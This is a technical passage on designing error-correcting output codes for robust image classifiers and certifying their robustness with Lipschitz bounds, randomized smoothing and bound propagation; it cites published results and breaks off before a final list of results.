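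To check this on CIFAR-100, Kumoi and colleagues drew new labels from a trained network's probabilities, so they knew the true probability of every class. The class-level model fitted the measured covariance well, with an R² between 0.64 and 0.83. Averaged over pairs of classes, the effective distance of the triple code was at most 1.04 times that of the pair code, which explains why its larger Hamming distance brought no gain. However, the Gaussian model overestimated the loss by a factor of about six.

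### Why an attacker's errors do not cancel

These results all concern random noise. σ measures how far trained bit classifiers deviate from the true probabilities on ordinary images. It has no fixed relation to the budget ε, and neither κ nor d_eff can be converted into a certified radius.

The argument for exponential decay also assumes that errors in d bits add up to only about σ√d, which holds for random errors because some help the rival and others hurt it. The assumption fails if one perturbation can shift all d relevant log-odds by u in the rival's favour. The total shift is then ud, the lead is gd, and the attack succeeds whenever u > g, for any d. An attacker who can move all the bits together gets the same effect as class-level noise.

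Pairs of bit classifiers that are wrong on the same clean images are worth avoiding, because they probably rely on the same features, and a perturbation that fools one is likely to fool the other. Low error correlation on clean images is much weaker evidence that the bits will fail separately under attack, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs on which they fail together.

### Separating the columns

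To keep the bit classifiers' tasks different, Song and colleagues measure the separation of two columns by the variation of information, the amount of information lost and gained in going from one column's split of the classes to the other's. It is zero for identical or complementary columns and two bits for independent balanced columns. Columns 2 and 10 of the running example, which agree on eight of the ten classes, have a variation of information of 1.44 bits. They search for a table by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually stops accepting changes for the worse, with separate penalties for close rows and close columns.

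Their best evidence for the second penalty comes from a 30-bit table that they deliberately made worse by using 15 columns followed by their complements. Its rows remain far apart, but half of its tasks are duplicates. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and brings the image back within the allowed budget after each one. At an L_∞ budget of 0.04, about 10/255, accuracy was 31.1% with this table and 71.6% with 30 separated columns. On clean images, accuracy was 84.0% and 85.1%, respectively.

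Gupta and Amin's *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification* (2021) turns the choice into an optimization problem with a provable answer. It starts from the exhaustive code and gives each column a variable that is 1 if the column is used and 0 if not. The solver picks at most N columns to maximize the smallest row distance, without using two columns that are too similar. If all the columns in a group are too similar to one another, at most one can be chosen, so a single constraint for the group replaces a separate one for every pair. This cuts the number of constraints from 11,475 to 695 for ten classes, and from 616 million to about 1.1 million for 18 classes.

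For ten classes and 20 bits, the method gives a table with d = 10, so t = 4. The solver proved that no table has a larger d under the column rule, which here requires any two columns to differ on at least three classes. Columns 2 and 10 of the running example would break this rule. A builder should also apply the rule to near-complements. The method can also exclude columns that split the classes very unevenly, or put more distance between classes that are easy to confuse. Kumoi and colleagues' lower bound supports the second option, because it depends on the distance between the two most probable classes.

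Gupta and Amin trained a separate ResNet-18 for each bit, without any adversarial training, and reached about 76% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under a 30-step PGD attack the accuracies were:

| Classifier | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| integer-programming code | 24.0% | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| random dense code | 24.2% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| one class against the rest | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
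| ordinary multiclass network | 15.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The coded networks do better, but they lose most of their accuracy at the smallest budget. Distance does not explain the ranking either. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the random dense code kept 16.3% accuracy and the optimized code kept 4.8%, although the optimized code had the larger minimum row distance (10, compared with 8 for the random code).

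The attack used gradients of the same scores that the classifier used for its predictions, which removes one common source of false robustness. But accuracy barely fell when the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255, which can mean that the gradients are useless on the remaining images. Gupta and Amin called for tests with decision-based attacks, which need only the predicted label, and for certified defences.

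### Code length and shared layers

For accuracy on clean images, the experiments of Kumoi and colleagues suggest stopping at a distance of a few dozen. Even that requires a long code, since by the Plotkin bound ten classes need at least 69 bits to reach d = 38. Before reaching that distance, a builder can check whether more columns are likely to help by counting the wrong bits for each held-out image. If far more images have t + 1 wrong bits than independent errors would produce, new columns will mostly be wrong on the same images unless their tasks or networks are different.

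Under attack the case for length is weaker. Song and colleagues' system, which they call ECNN, had the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the PGD attack with budget 0.04:

| Bits | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.2% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 48.5% | 71.6% |

The code does not explain the jump at the end, since t can be at most 6 with 25 bits and at most 7 with 30. In attack tests on other output-coded networks, longer codes were not more robust.

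Another of Song and colleagues' experiments shows that 71.6% is too high. When they compared ECNN with adversarial training, they ran PGD for 200 steps at the smaller budget of 0.03, and a 30-bit ECNN with the same settings kept only 59.6% accuracy. Every perturbation within 0.03 is also allowed within 0.04, so accuracy at 0.04 cannot be higher than at 0.03. Unless the two training runs produced very different networks, the attack behind the 71.6% must have missed many adversarial examples. Song and colleagues also tried two attacks tailored to coded networks on a closely related version of ECNN, which kept 79.1% and 81.5% accuracy. They concede that the attacks' settings were probably not optimal.

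The same caution applies to their comparison of shared and separate networks. In ECNN, all thirty bits share the first eight of nine blocks of layers and the final linear layer, but each bit has its own ninth block. ECNN has about 490,000 parameters, while a version with no shared layers has 8.2 million. The larger version was less accurate both on clean images (79.2% versus 85.1%) and under PGD (51.1% versus 71.6%). Song and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to overfitting, so the comparison does not separate the effect of sharing layers from that of network size.

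Sharing has a clear drawback in principle, because a perturbation that distorts the output of the eighth block reaches every bit at once. Separate networks remove that common path, but they still learn from the same images and may rely on the same features. N separate networks also require N times the training and computation.

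## Certifying each bit separately

By the flip-count condition, hard decoding returns the true class whenever B(x, ε) is at most t. The simplest sound way to bound the flip count is to try to certify each bit separately and count the failures.

### From bit radii to a class radius

For each bit i, let r_i be a certified radius, meaning that no smaller input change can make the bit differ from the codeword of the true class. If the bit is already wrong on the clean image, set r_i = 0. Sort the radii from smallest to largest and write r_(k) for the k-th. Then

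**hard decoding returns the true class for every perturbation smaller than r_(t+1).**

The proof is a counting argument. If ‖δ‖ < r_(t+1), the bits ranked t + 1 to N all have radii larger than ‖δ‖, so they stay correct. At most t bits can then be wrong, and the decoder corrects any t errors. By the same argument, B(x, ε) is at most the number of bits with r_i ≤ ε.

Suppose that on one image the sixteen bits of the running example have the radii

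0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, and eight larger values.

Here t = 3, so the certified radius is the fourth smallest value, 0.20. The bit that is already wrong and the next two use up the three errors that the code can correct. A system that needed every bit to be right would have a radius of 0.

In deployment nobody knows the true class, so the builder uses the codeword of the predicted class and sets r_i = 0 for every bit that doesn't match it. The result certifies only that the prediction is stable.

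A slightly longer count gives a better radius. Suppose that the codeword of a rival class j differs from the true one in d_j positions. Errors elsewhere move the output equally far from both codewords, so only these d_j bits matter. If w of them are wrong, the output differs from the true codeword in w of the positions and from the rival's in d_j − w. The rival can tie or win only if w ≥ d_j/2. So let

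R_j = the ceil(d_j/2)-th smallest radius among the d_j bits on which the two codewords differ.

The smallest R_j over all rivals is a certified radius. It is at least r_(t+1), because ceil(d_j/2) is at least t + 1 and removing values from a list cannot lower its k-th smallest entry.

In the running example, each R_j is the fourth smallest of eight radii. The certificate stays at 0.20 only if the four weakest bits all lie among the eight positions where the true class's codeword differs from a single rival's. This happens in 594 of the 1,820 possible placements of those four bits, the same placements in which four errors produce a tie. In all the others, the certificate is at least 0.25.

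Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) state this rule for voting ensembles in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*. The members of such an ensemble all answer the same two-class question, so they form a repetition code. The rule sorts the members' radii from largest to smallest and takes the first radius at which the members counted so far hold more than half of the voting weight. With 20 equal votes, this is the eleventh largest radius, which is the tenth smallest, as the formula for d = 20 requires. They trained each new member with extra weight on the images that the previous members had failed to certify. For telling a handwritten 1 from a 5, certified accuracy at an L_2 radius of 0.8 was 96.3% with 20 voting members and 91.6% with one. For telling a 2 from a 6, it was 89.6% in both cases.

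### What a larger distance buys

If t rose to 7 and the eight smallest radii stayed the same, the certificate would rise from 0.20 to 0.35. But a larger distance requires more bits, and some of those will have small radii too. Extending the running example to 32 bits gives d = 16 and t = 7. If the sixteen new bits have the same radii as the old ones, every radius appears twice in the sorted list, so the eighth smallest is 0.20 and the certificate does not change.

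R_j is the median radius of the bits that separate two classes, or the lower of the two middle values if the number of those bits is even. A longer code of equal quality has the same median, so the certificate depends on the proportion of weak bits.

If all sixteen radii are 0.20, the certificate is 0.20 for every value of t, so increasing the minimum distance does not improve it. The code lets the builder ignore the bits with the smallest radii, but the certificate can never exceed the largest radius.

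The result can be exact. In the earlier example of fifteen spread thresholds, the eighth smallest bit radius equals the true radius of 0.08, because lowering the input crosses the thresholds one after another. On images, two bits may need different perturbations to flip. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, call certifying predictions one by one and counting them "naïve", because it implicitly allows the attacker a different input for each prediction. A joint certificate can remove that slack.

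### Dividing the score by a Lipschitz constant

A bit cannot change sign until its score has moved all the way to zero. If L_i is a Lipschitz constant of the score z_i, and c_i is the bit's correct value, then

r_i = c_i z_i / L_i if the bit is right, and 0 otherwise.

The Lipschitz constant L_i must match the norm used to measure the perturbation. For an L_2 budget, L_i must bound the L_2 norm of the score's gradient, and for an L_∞ budget, it must bound the gradient's L_1 norm. A score of 0.8 with L_i = 4 gives a certified radius of 0.8/4 = 0.20.

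If the bits are outputs of one network, each should have its own Lipschitz constant. In the L_2 norm, a valid L_i is the product of the earlier layers' constants and the length of output i's weight vector. A constant for the whole output vector is also valid for each bit, but it can be much larger. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* states that the square of this joint constant is at most the sum of the squares of the individual ones. For sixteen bits with equal constants, the joint constant can be up to four times as large, which would reduce the radii to a quarter of their size.

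Computing a bit's certified radius from its probability instead of its score also makes the radius smaller. The sigmoid function, whose steepest slope is 1/4, converts a score of 3 to a probability of 0.953. The score gives a radius of 3/L_i, but the probability gives only (0.953 − 0.5)/(L_i/4) = 1.81/L_i. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* corrects an earlier paper that gave the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, which would reduce the radius to 0.45/L_i. All three radii are sound, but the score gives the largest.

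Underestimating L_i is worse, because it produces false certificates. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer in L_2 is its spectral norm, which software approximates by repeated multiplication. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the common method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, but a sound certificate needs a method that approaches it from above, such as Gram iteration.

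Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Murray tested a formally verified certifier on three ordinary image networks and found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual budgets found no false certificates on the test images. Murray then altered the networks by adding huge constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors. The altered CIFAR-10 network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, yet the search found that 370 of its certificates (7.9%) were false. Ignoring rounding is therefore reasonable for a network the builder trained, but risky for weights from an untrusted source.

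### Smoothing each bit

Randomized smoothing needs no information about the network's layers. The system adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the bit classifier on many such noisy copies and takes the majority answer. Let p_i be the probability that bit i is right on a noisy copy. The majority answer then has the L_2 radius

r_i = σΦ⁻¹(p_i) if p_i > 1/2, and 0 otherwise,

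where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25, a bit that is right on 90% of noisy copies has a radius of 0.32, and one that is right on 99% has a radius of 0.58.

The formula comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that it is another case of dividing a score by a Lipschitz constant. The score is Φ⁻¹(p_i), which is zero when the vote is tied, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/σ for any bit classifier. Among classifiers with a given p_i, the score changes fastest when the decision boundary is flat, and in that case the radius is exact.

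The formula works better for bits than for ordinary multiclass predictions. The usual procedure merges all the wrong answers into a single alternative, which loses nothing for a bit because it has only one wrong answer, but can weaken the certificate when there are many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that merging certifies nothing once the top class's probability falls to one half, even if that class is still well ahead of the runner-up. In an experiment in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), bounding the runner-up separately raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

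Because nobody can compute p_i exactly for a deep network, the system counts how often the bit is right on n noisy copies of the input and derives a lower bound on p_i. This is usually the Clopper–Pearson bound for binomial counts, which fails with a chosen probability. With N bits, these failure probabilities add up. If each of sixteen bounds fails with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 0.016. To keep the total at α, the builder sets each bound's failure probability to α/N.

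This addition is valid even when the failures are correlated, so all the bits can share the same noisy copies. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, do this to certify the pixel labels of an image. They also found that a single unstable pixel can ruin a certificate based on the smallest radius, and let their system abstain on such pixels. An output code can instead count an unstable bit among its t errors.

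Dividing α among the bits reduces each bit's certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, a bit that is right on every copy has a radius of 3.81σ if it is certified alone and 3.73σ if it is one of sixteen. For a bit that is right on 90% of the copies, with σ = 0.25, the radius falls from 0.316 to 0.315.

Dividing α by N is also more cautious than necessary. Let R be the (t+1)-th smallest of the true radii, and pick t + 1 bits whose true radii are at most R. The reported certificate can exceed R only if at least one of these bits has a false bound, so a failure probability of α/(t+1) per bit is enough. In the running example, this is α/4.

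In deployment, the system must also guess the class before it can count agreements with a codeword. Cohen and colleagues' procedure guesses from a small batch of noisy copies and computes the bound from a fresh batch, because reusing the first would bias the bound. For an output code, the majority values of the bits in the first batch determine the decoded class, and the second batch is used to count how often each bit agrees with that class's codeword.

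The certificate covers only the majority answers of the smoothed bits, so a builder who deploys the original bit classifiers has no guarantee. The bit classifiers also need training on noisy images, or p_i will be close to one half. For smoothed one-hot networks on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at an L_2 radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58% by training against attacks on the smoothed classifier. An output-coded system has to beat such figures to justify its extra bits.

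### Voting before or after decoding

A builder can also decode each noisy copy first and then take the majority class. This requires estimating only one probability, so α doesn't have to be divided. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to perceptual hashes, short codes that platforms compare to recognize copies of an image. It smooths the final "match" or "no match" decision instead of each part of the hash, and reports certified L_2 radii of about 0.3 for all eight hashes tested.

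The better order depends on how the bits fail under noise. Suppose that each of the sixteen bits is right on 90% of noisy copies and that their errors are independent. At most three bits are then wrong on 93% of copies, so the decoded class has a radius of at least 1.49σ. Certifying the bits separately gives 1.28σ, the radius of each bit. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes a similar gain from combining classifiers before the vote. In one example, using 50 classifiers instead of one raised the expected radius by 191%. If the bits all fail on the same copies, however, the two orders give the same radius.

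With noisier bits, voting on each bit before decoding can give the better guarantee. If each bit is right on 70% of copies, again independently, only 25% of copies have three or fewer wrong bits. Decoding each copy before voting then no longer guarantees that the true class wins, while voting on each bit first still gives a radius of 0.52σ.

### Propagating bounds through the network

Bound propagation starts from a fixed budget ε and computes an interval that contains the score z_i for every allowed input. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, works layer by layer. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths ρ, its outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|ρ, where |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. At a ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, interval arithmetic applies the ReLU function to both ends of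 the interval.

Bit i is safe at ε if the lower end of the interval for c_i z_i is above zero. One run gives the intervals for all N bits, and if at most t bits are not safe, the class is certified at ε. To find a radius for each bit, the builder repeats the run with different budgets, halving the search range each time, and sets

r_i = the largest tested ε at which the lower bound on c_i z_i is positive.

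A network with one input and two hidden units shows how much the methods can differ. Let h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x) and z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. At x = 1 the score z is 0.5, and the bit flips only when x falls to −0.5, so the true radius is 1.5.

| Method | Radius at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| score over the product of the layers' constants | 0.25 |
| score over the exact Lipschitz constant | 0.50 |
| interval arithmetic | 0.25 |
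| linear bounds | 1.50 |
| smoothing, with p known exactly | 1.50 |

Each layer can stretch a vector by up to √2, so multiplying the two layers' bounds gives 2, although the slope of z is never steeper than 1. Interval arithmetic allows h₁ to fall while h₂ rises, which is impossible because both depend on the same x. Linear bounds avoid this by enclosing each unit between two straight-line functions of x, so that the dependence on x that the units share cancels. Smoothing is exact here because a single threshold separates the two answers. The last two methods work less well on deep networks, because each ReLU unit whose input may have either sign can loosen the linear bounds, and smoothing is generally not exact for the curved decision boundaries of real networks.

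### Cost and choice of method

The Lipschitz method needs the least computation. The builder computes the constants once per network, and each image then needs one forward pass and a check that takes Murray's certifier milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In Murray's comparison, the bound-propagation verifier GPUPoly was more than ten times slower, and it lost most of its certificates on most of the networks once it allowed for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. However, the comparison favours Murray's method because the networks came from earlier work on Lipschitz certification. On ordinary networks, the product of the layers' constants is usually too loose a bound to be useful.

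Smoothing works with networks of any size but typically takes 100,000 noisy copies per image, according to Horváth and colleagues. One network with sixteen outputs needs 100,000 forward passes per image, and sixteen separate networks need 1.6 million. *RRISE* (2026) replaces the sampling with a second model that predicts the probability in one pass, then subtracts a safety margin measured on calibration images. This kind of calibration assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, which may not be true of an attacker's images.

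A builder may use different methods for different bits, or take the larger of a Lipschitz radius and a bound-propagation radius for the same bit. A smoothed radius is valid only if the deployed system uses the smoothed version of that bit. The builder must convert all the radii to the same norm before sorting them, for example by dividing a smoothed L_2 radius by √n to get an L_∞ radius.

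## Certifying how many bits one perturbation can flip

Certifying each bit separately gives too small a radius whenever the bits need different perturbations. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, bit 1 flips when the first number falls by 0.20, and bit 2 flips when the second falls by 0.20. Each bit has an L_2 radius of 0.20, but flipping both requires a perturbation of size √(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.28. If the code corrects one error and all the other bits are safe, the true radius is at least 0.28, but certifying each bit separately gives only 0.20.

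No formula based on the radii alone could do better, because the radii would be the same if both bits depended on the first number, and then a single change of 0.20 would flip both. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) shows that if each certificate is only a radius, the best joint count equals the separate one. A joint certificate must therefore use some information about the directions in which each bit is weak.

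### Bounding several scores at once

Let m_i be the distance that score z_i must travel before bit i is wrong. This is c_i z_i if the bit is right and 0 if it is already wrong. For a set S of bits, let L_S be a Lipschitz constant of those outputs taken together, so that the vector of their scores moves by at most L_S‖δ‖₂. Then

**making every bit in S wrong requires ‖δ‖₂ ≥ √(Σ m_i²) / L_S, with the sum running over S.**

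This holds because each score in S has to move by at least m_i, so the vector of scores has to move by at least √(Σ m_i²). The vector cannot move by more than L_S‖δ‖₂.

The flip count exceeds t only if one perturbation makes some set of t + 1 bits wrong, so the smallest value of the bound over all sets of t + 1 bits is a certified radius. In the running example, the builder only has to check the 594 sets of four bits in which errors can cause a tie with a rival.

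The constants are easy to compute if the last layer is linear. Let K be a Lipschitz constant of the composition of all the earlier layers. Then L_S is K times the spectral norm of the matrix formed by the rows of the last weight matrix that belong to S. For four bits, this norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of a 4 × 4 matrix.

How much the joint bound gains depends on the gradients. Suppose that the scores are linear, that every m_i equals m, and that every gradient has length g, so each bit alone has a radius of m/g. Multiply each gradient by its bit's correct value, and let ρ ≥ 0 be the cosine of the angle between any two of the results. Then L_S = g√(1 + tρ), and flipping t + 1 bits costs

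√((t + 1)/(1 + tρ))

times as much as flipping one. With aligned gradients (ρ = 1) the factor is 1, because the perturbation that flips one bit flips them all. With orthogonal gradients (ρ = 0) it is √(t + 1), or 2 in the running example.

| Cosine ρ | t = 3 | t = 15 | Limit for large t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | none |

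Any fixed alignment ρ between gradients caps the gain at 1/√ρ, much as shared noise caps the effective distance. Even with orthogonal gradients, the gain on real images cannot grow indefinitely, because the distance between images of different classes limits the radius of any classifier.

The joint bound can also be worse than the separate one. If the gradients are aligned, a single constant for all sixteen outputs is 4g, so the bound for four bits is 2m/(4g), half the separate radius. It is safer to compute L_S for each set and use either the resulting radius or the largest single-bit radius in the set, whichever is larger.

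A Lipschitz constant also doesn't capture the conflict between two scores when every change that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. No perturbation can flip both bits in that case, but L_S is g√2, so the bound is still only m/g.

Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, measure conflict between models by the share of directions that reduce every model's confidence in the right class. The share is one half if the gradients are aligned and about 1/2ⁿ for n orthogonal gradients, so 1/16 for four bits. But an attacker does not pick directions at random. As long as the gradients are linearly independent, which sixteen gradients in 3,072 dimensions almost always are, some direction weakens every bit. In the orthogonal case, attacking four bits this way takes a perturbation only twice as large as attacking one. Adam and Speciel warn against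 comparing ensembles by this measure alone. Three copies of one adversarially trained network have the worst possible share, but may well be more robust than three different networks with ordinary training.

### Bits that read different parts of the input

If each bit classifier reads its own part of the input, the attacker has to pay for each part. Let r_i be the L_p radius of bit i, and let δ_i be the piece of the perturbation that falls in its part. Flipping the bits in S requires ‖δ_i‖_p ≥ r_i for each of them. Since the pieces do not overlap, the p-th powers of their sizes add up:

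‖δ‖_p ≥ (Σ r_i^p)^(1/p).

If the t + 1 weakest bits all have radius r, the joint radius is (t + 1)^(1/p) · r. In the running example this is 4r in L_1 and 2r in L_2, but only r in L_∞, because an L_∞ attacker can change every part by the full ε at once.

Uneven radii reduce the gain from certifying the bits jointly. In the earlier example, the four weakest bits had radii 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and the separate certificate was 0.20. If those bits depend on disjoint parts of the input, the joint certificate is 0.35 in L_1 and 0.23 in L_2.

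The exponent 1/p also appears in the certified radius for ordinary classifiers. To change the winning class, an attacker must close the gap between two scores, and the smallest change that does so moves each score by half the gap. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives a radius of 2^(1/p)/2 times the gap divided by L, and proves that no larger radius can be certified from the gap and L alone.

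Under an L_∞ budget, bits whose scores conflict over the same pixels can be harder to flip together than bits that depend on disjoint parts of the input. Suppose four linear scores depend equally strongly on every pixel, but the signs of their gradients are unrelated. On one eighth of the pixels, a change in one direction weakens all four bits. On half of them, it weakens three bits and strengthens the fourth, and on the other three eighths, it weakens two and strengthens two. The best perturbation therefore lowers each score at only 1/8 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/8 of the rate possible when attacking one bit alone, so flipping all four takes 8/3, or about 2.7, times the budget needed to flip one. With linear scores, flipping several bits together takes a larger L_∞ budget than flipping the hardest one alone only if the bits conflict in this way.

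### Dividing the attacker's budget

Schuchardt and colleagues turned the idea of disjoint parts into an algorithm in *Collective Robustness Certificates*. Each prediction has a receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it, and a smallest perturbation budget at which its own certificate fails. An optimizer divides the total budget over the input to maximize the number of predictions whose receptive fields receive enough for their certificates to fail. This maximum is an upper bound on the number of predictions that one perturbation can change.

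The method was tested on neural networks that label every node of a graph from a small neighbourhood. On Citeseer, a graph of 2,110 scientific papers, it raised the average number of attribute deletions that could be certified against from 7.18 to 351.73. The gain is so large because most neighbourhoods in a graph of this size do not overlap. If every prediction depends on the whole input, the method gives the same result as certifying each prediction separately.

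The same program would bound B(x, ε) for an output code if each bit classifier used only a fixed window of the image. Bit classifiers normally use the whole image, so the program would offer no improvement for them.

Localized smoothing relaxes this requirement. It smooths each output with its own pattern of noise, weak in the regions that matter most to that output and strong elsewhere. The certificate for output i then has the form Σ w_k |δ_k|^p < η_i, where the weight w_k is small wherever the noise is strong. The optimizer divides the budget as before, but weights the perturbation differently in each region.

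In an example with two bits, the image is split into left and right halves. Bit 1 is computed from copies of the image with noise of standard deviation 0.25 on the left half and 0.5 on the right, and bit 2 from copies with the reverse. Each bit is correct on 90% of its noisy copies. Each then has a certified L_2 radius of 0.32, but no perturbation with an L_2 norm below 0.41 can flip both.

For a code, this would require different bits to rely mainly on different regions of the picture, which seems unlikely. A bit that separates animals from vehicles and a bit that separates cats and trucks from dogs and ships both depend on the object in the picture. The noise patterns also differ between bits, so a shared network can no longer use the same noisy copies for all of them.

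Solving the budget problem exactly can be slow, so these methods usually let the optimizer count a prediction as partly broken. This relaxation can only raise the bound on the number of flipped bits, so the certificate stays valid. Since the true count is a whole number, a bound of 3.8 still proves that at most three bits flip. However, the relaxation can loosen the bound by more than the joint treatment tightens it. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024), the relaxed certificate was no better than the separate one against small attacks, so the paper combined the two.

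### Adding up linear bounds

Bound propagation can directly account for conflicts between bits. Suppose a weighted average of the correct-signed scores c_i z_i over a set S of bits stays positive for every allowed perturbation. Then at least one of those scores is positive under each one, so no allowed perturbation makes every bit in S wrong.

For each bit, linear bound propagation gives a vector a_i and a number b_i such that c_i z_i ≥ a_i·δ + b_i for every δ within the budget. With weights λ_i that are non-negative and add up to 1, the average is at least

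Σ λ_i b_i − ε‖Σ λ_i a_i‖_q,

where the L_q norm is the one that matches the budget: L_1 for an L_∞ budget and L_2 for an L_2 budget. The gradients go into the sum before anyone takes its norm, so opposing entries cancel. For example, let a₁ = (1, 1), a₂ = (1, −1), b₁ = b₂ = 1 and ε = 0.6 in L_∞. Each bit alone has the lower bound 1 − 0.6 · 2 = −0.2, so neither is certified. Their average has the gradient (1, 0) and the lower bound 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so at most one of them can be wrong.

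*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) uses this formula to choose the weights of an averaged ensemble. On MNIST at an L_∞ budget of 0.3, twelve equally weighted networks left 36% of the images without a correct, certified prediction, and optimizing the weights reduced this to 34%. The improvement is small, but all twelve networks had already gone through certified training.

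Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, got a larger gain by training the networks to have different weaknesses. Each of their ten networks learned to be robust on images of one digit only. They merged the ten into a single large network that averages the outputs, and certified that. At an L_∞ budget of 0.1, they certified:

| Classifier | MNIST images certified | Error on clean images |
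|---|---|---|
| one network, trained to be robust on all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| average of two networks | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| average of five | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| average of ten | 85.6% | 1.5% |

Part of the improvement may come from size, since the ten networks together have ten times as many parameters as the single one. Separate certificates were almost useless for a majority vote of five networks, in large part because training had made only one of the five robust on any given digit, and a majority needs three.

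An average is a soft vote, so the 85.6% does not bound the number of wrong networks. But Jonas and Evans also prove that if the average is robust, at least one member stays right. Applying this result to every set of t + 1 bits in a code bounds B(x, ε) by t, which is the argument at the start of this subsection with equal weights. The running example requires up to 1,820 checks per image, though they can all share the same a_i and b_i. The bigger obstacle is bound propagation, which Jonas and Evans could not extend beyond very small networks.

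Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, count the errors instead of checking sets one by one. Their test case is a string of twenty images of binary digits, all distorted by the same perturbation, as a faulty camera might do. They want the largest Hamming distance between the true string and the string that the network reads. The method has three steps:

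1. Run an ordinary verifier on each digit and drop the digits that it proves safe.
2. Tighten the linear bounds of small groups of the remaining digits, choosing the bounds that best show that no perturbation fools the whole group.
3. Give each remaining digit a variable that is 1 if it is wrong, and let an integer-programming solver find the perturbation with the most wrong digits.

The proved Hamming distance, averaged over ten runs, was up to 8 out of 20 lower than with an earlier method that linked the digits only at the input. The verifier took less than eight seconds for twenty digits, but like other deterministic verifiers it does not scale to networks for ImageNet.

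To adapt this to an output code, the builder would replace the twenty images with one image and the twenty readings with N output bits. The solver's answer, plus the number of bits already wrong, would bound B(x, ε). Neither Jonas and Evans nor Banerjee and Singh try their methods on an output code, and no published system seems to have a jointly certified flip count.

### Smoothing the whole string

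Smoothing can also treat the bits jointly, and it works for large networks. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) certifies classifiers that name several objects in one photograph. The network assigns k′ labels to each noisy copy of the photograph, and the system outputs the k most frequent labels. The certificate is a number e such that at least e of the true labels remain in the output for every perturbation up to a given L_2 size.

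The joint bound considers u true labels together, whose probabilities of appearing on a noisy copy sum to P. A label picked at random from the k′ named labels belongs to this group with probability P/k′. A perturbation of size R cannot reduce this probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(P/k′) − R/σ). The probabilities of the u labels therefore still sum to at least k′ times this value, and the largest is at least 1/u of that sum. So an attacker who can push out either of two labels may be unable to push out both at once. On the photograph collection VOC 2007, at an L_2 radius of 0.5, on average at least 31.3% of the output labels were provably correct with the joint terms, and 23.6% without them.

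For a code, the labels would be the positions with a +. If every codeword has eight pluses, the system outputs the eight positions that are most often +. For each plus it misses, it outputs a false one, so two bits are wrong. If it gets e pluses right, the number of wrong bits is 16 − 2e, which is always even. Staying within t = 3 therefore means at most two wrong bits, so the certificate has to guarantee seven of the eight pluses.

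Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, compared this approach with two others on a problem very close to the flip count. The watermark is a 30-bit string hidden in an AI-generated image, and their detector reports a match if at least 83% of the bits it reads are correct, which allows five errors. They smoothed each bit separately, smoothed the string as a set of labels, and smoothed the number of matching bits. Smoothing the number of matching bits gave the lowest certified error rates.

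It counts the wrong bits W on each noisy copy and takes the median. The median on an attacked image stays at or below t for every perturbation smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(Pr(W ≤ t)),

where the probability refers to noisy copies of the original image. This is a joint certificate on the number of wrong bits, although for a smoothed count and not for the string of majority bits. *Center Smoothing* (2021) offers a more general version. It bounds how far any structured output can move under an L_2 perturbation, and with Hamming distance as the measure, it would bound the number of bits that change.

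Unlike a watermark detector, which is given the correct string in advance, a classifier is not given the correct class. Smoothing after decoding doesn't need it, because it takes a majority vote over the decoded classes. Decoding gives the correct class whenever W ≤ t, so the radius is at least the R above.

The gain over separate certificates can grow with the length of the code. In the earlier example, with each bit right on 90% of noisy copies, the separate certificate stays at 1.28σ for any length. For Hadamard codes with ten classes, smoothing after decoding guarantees:

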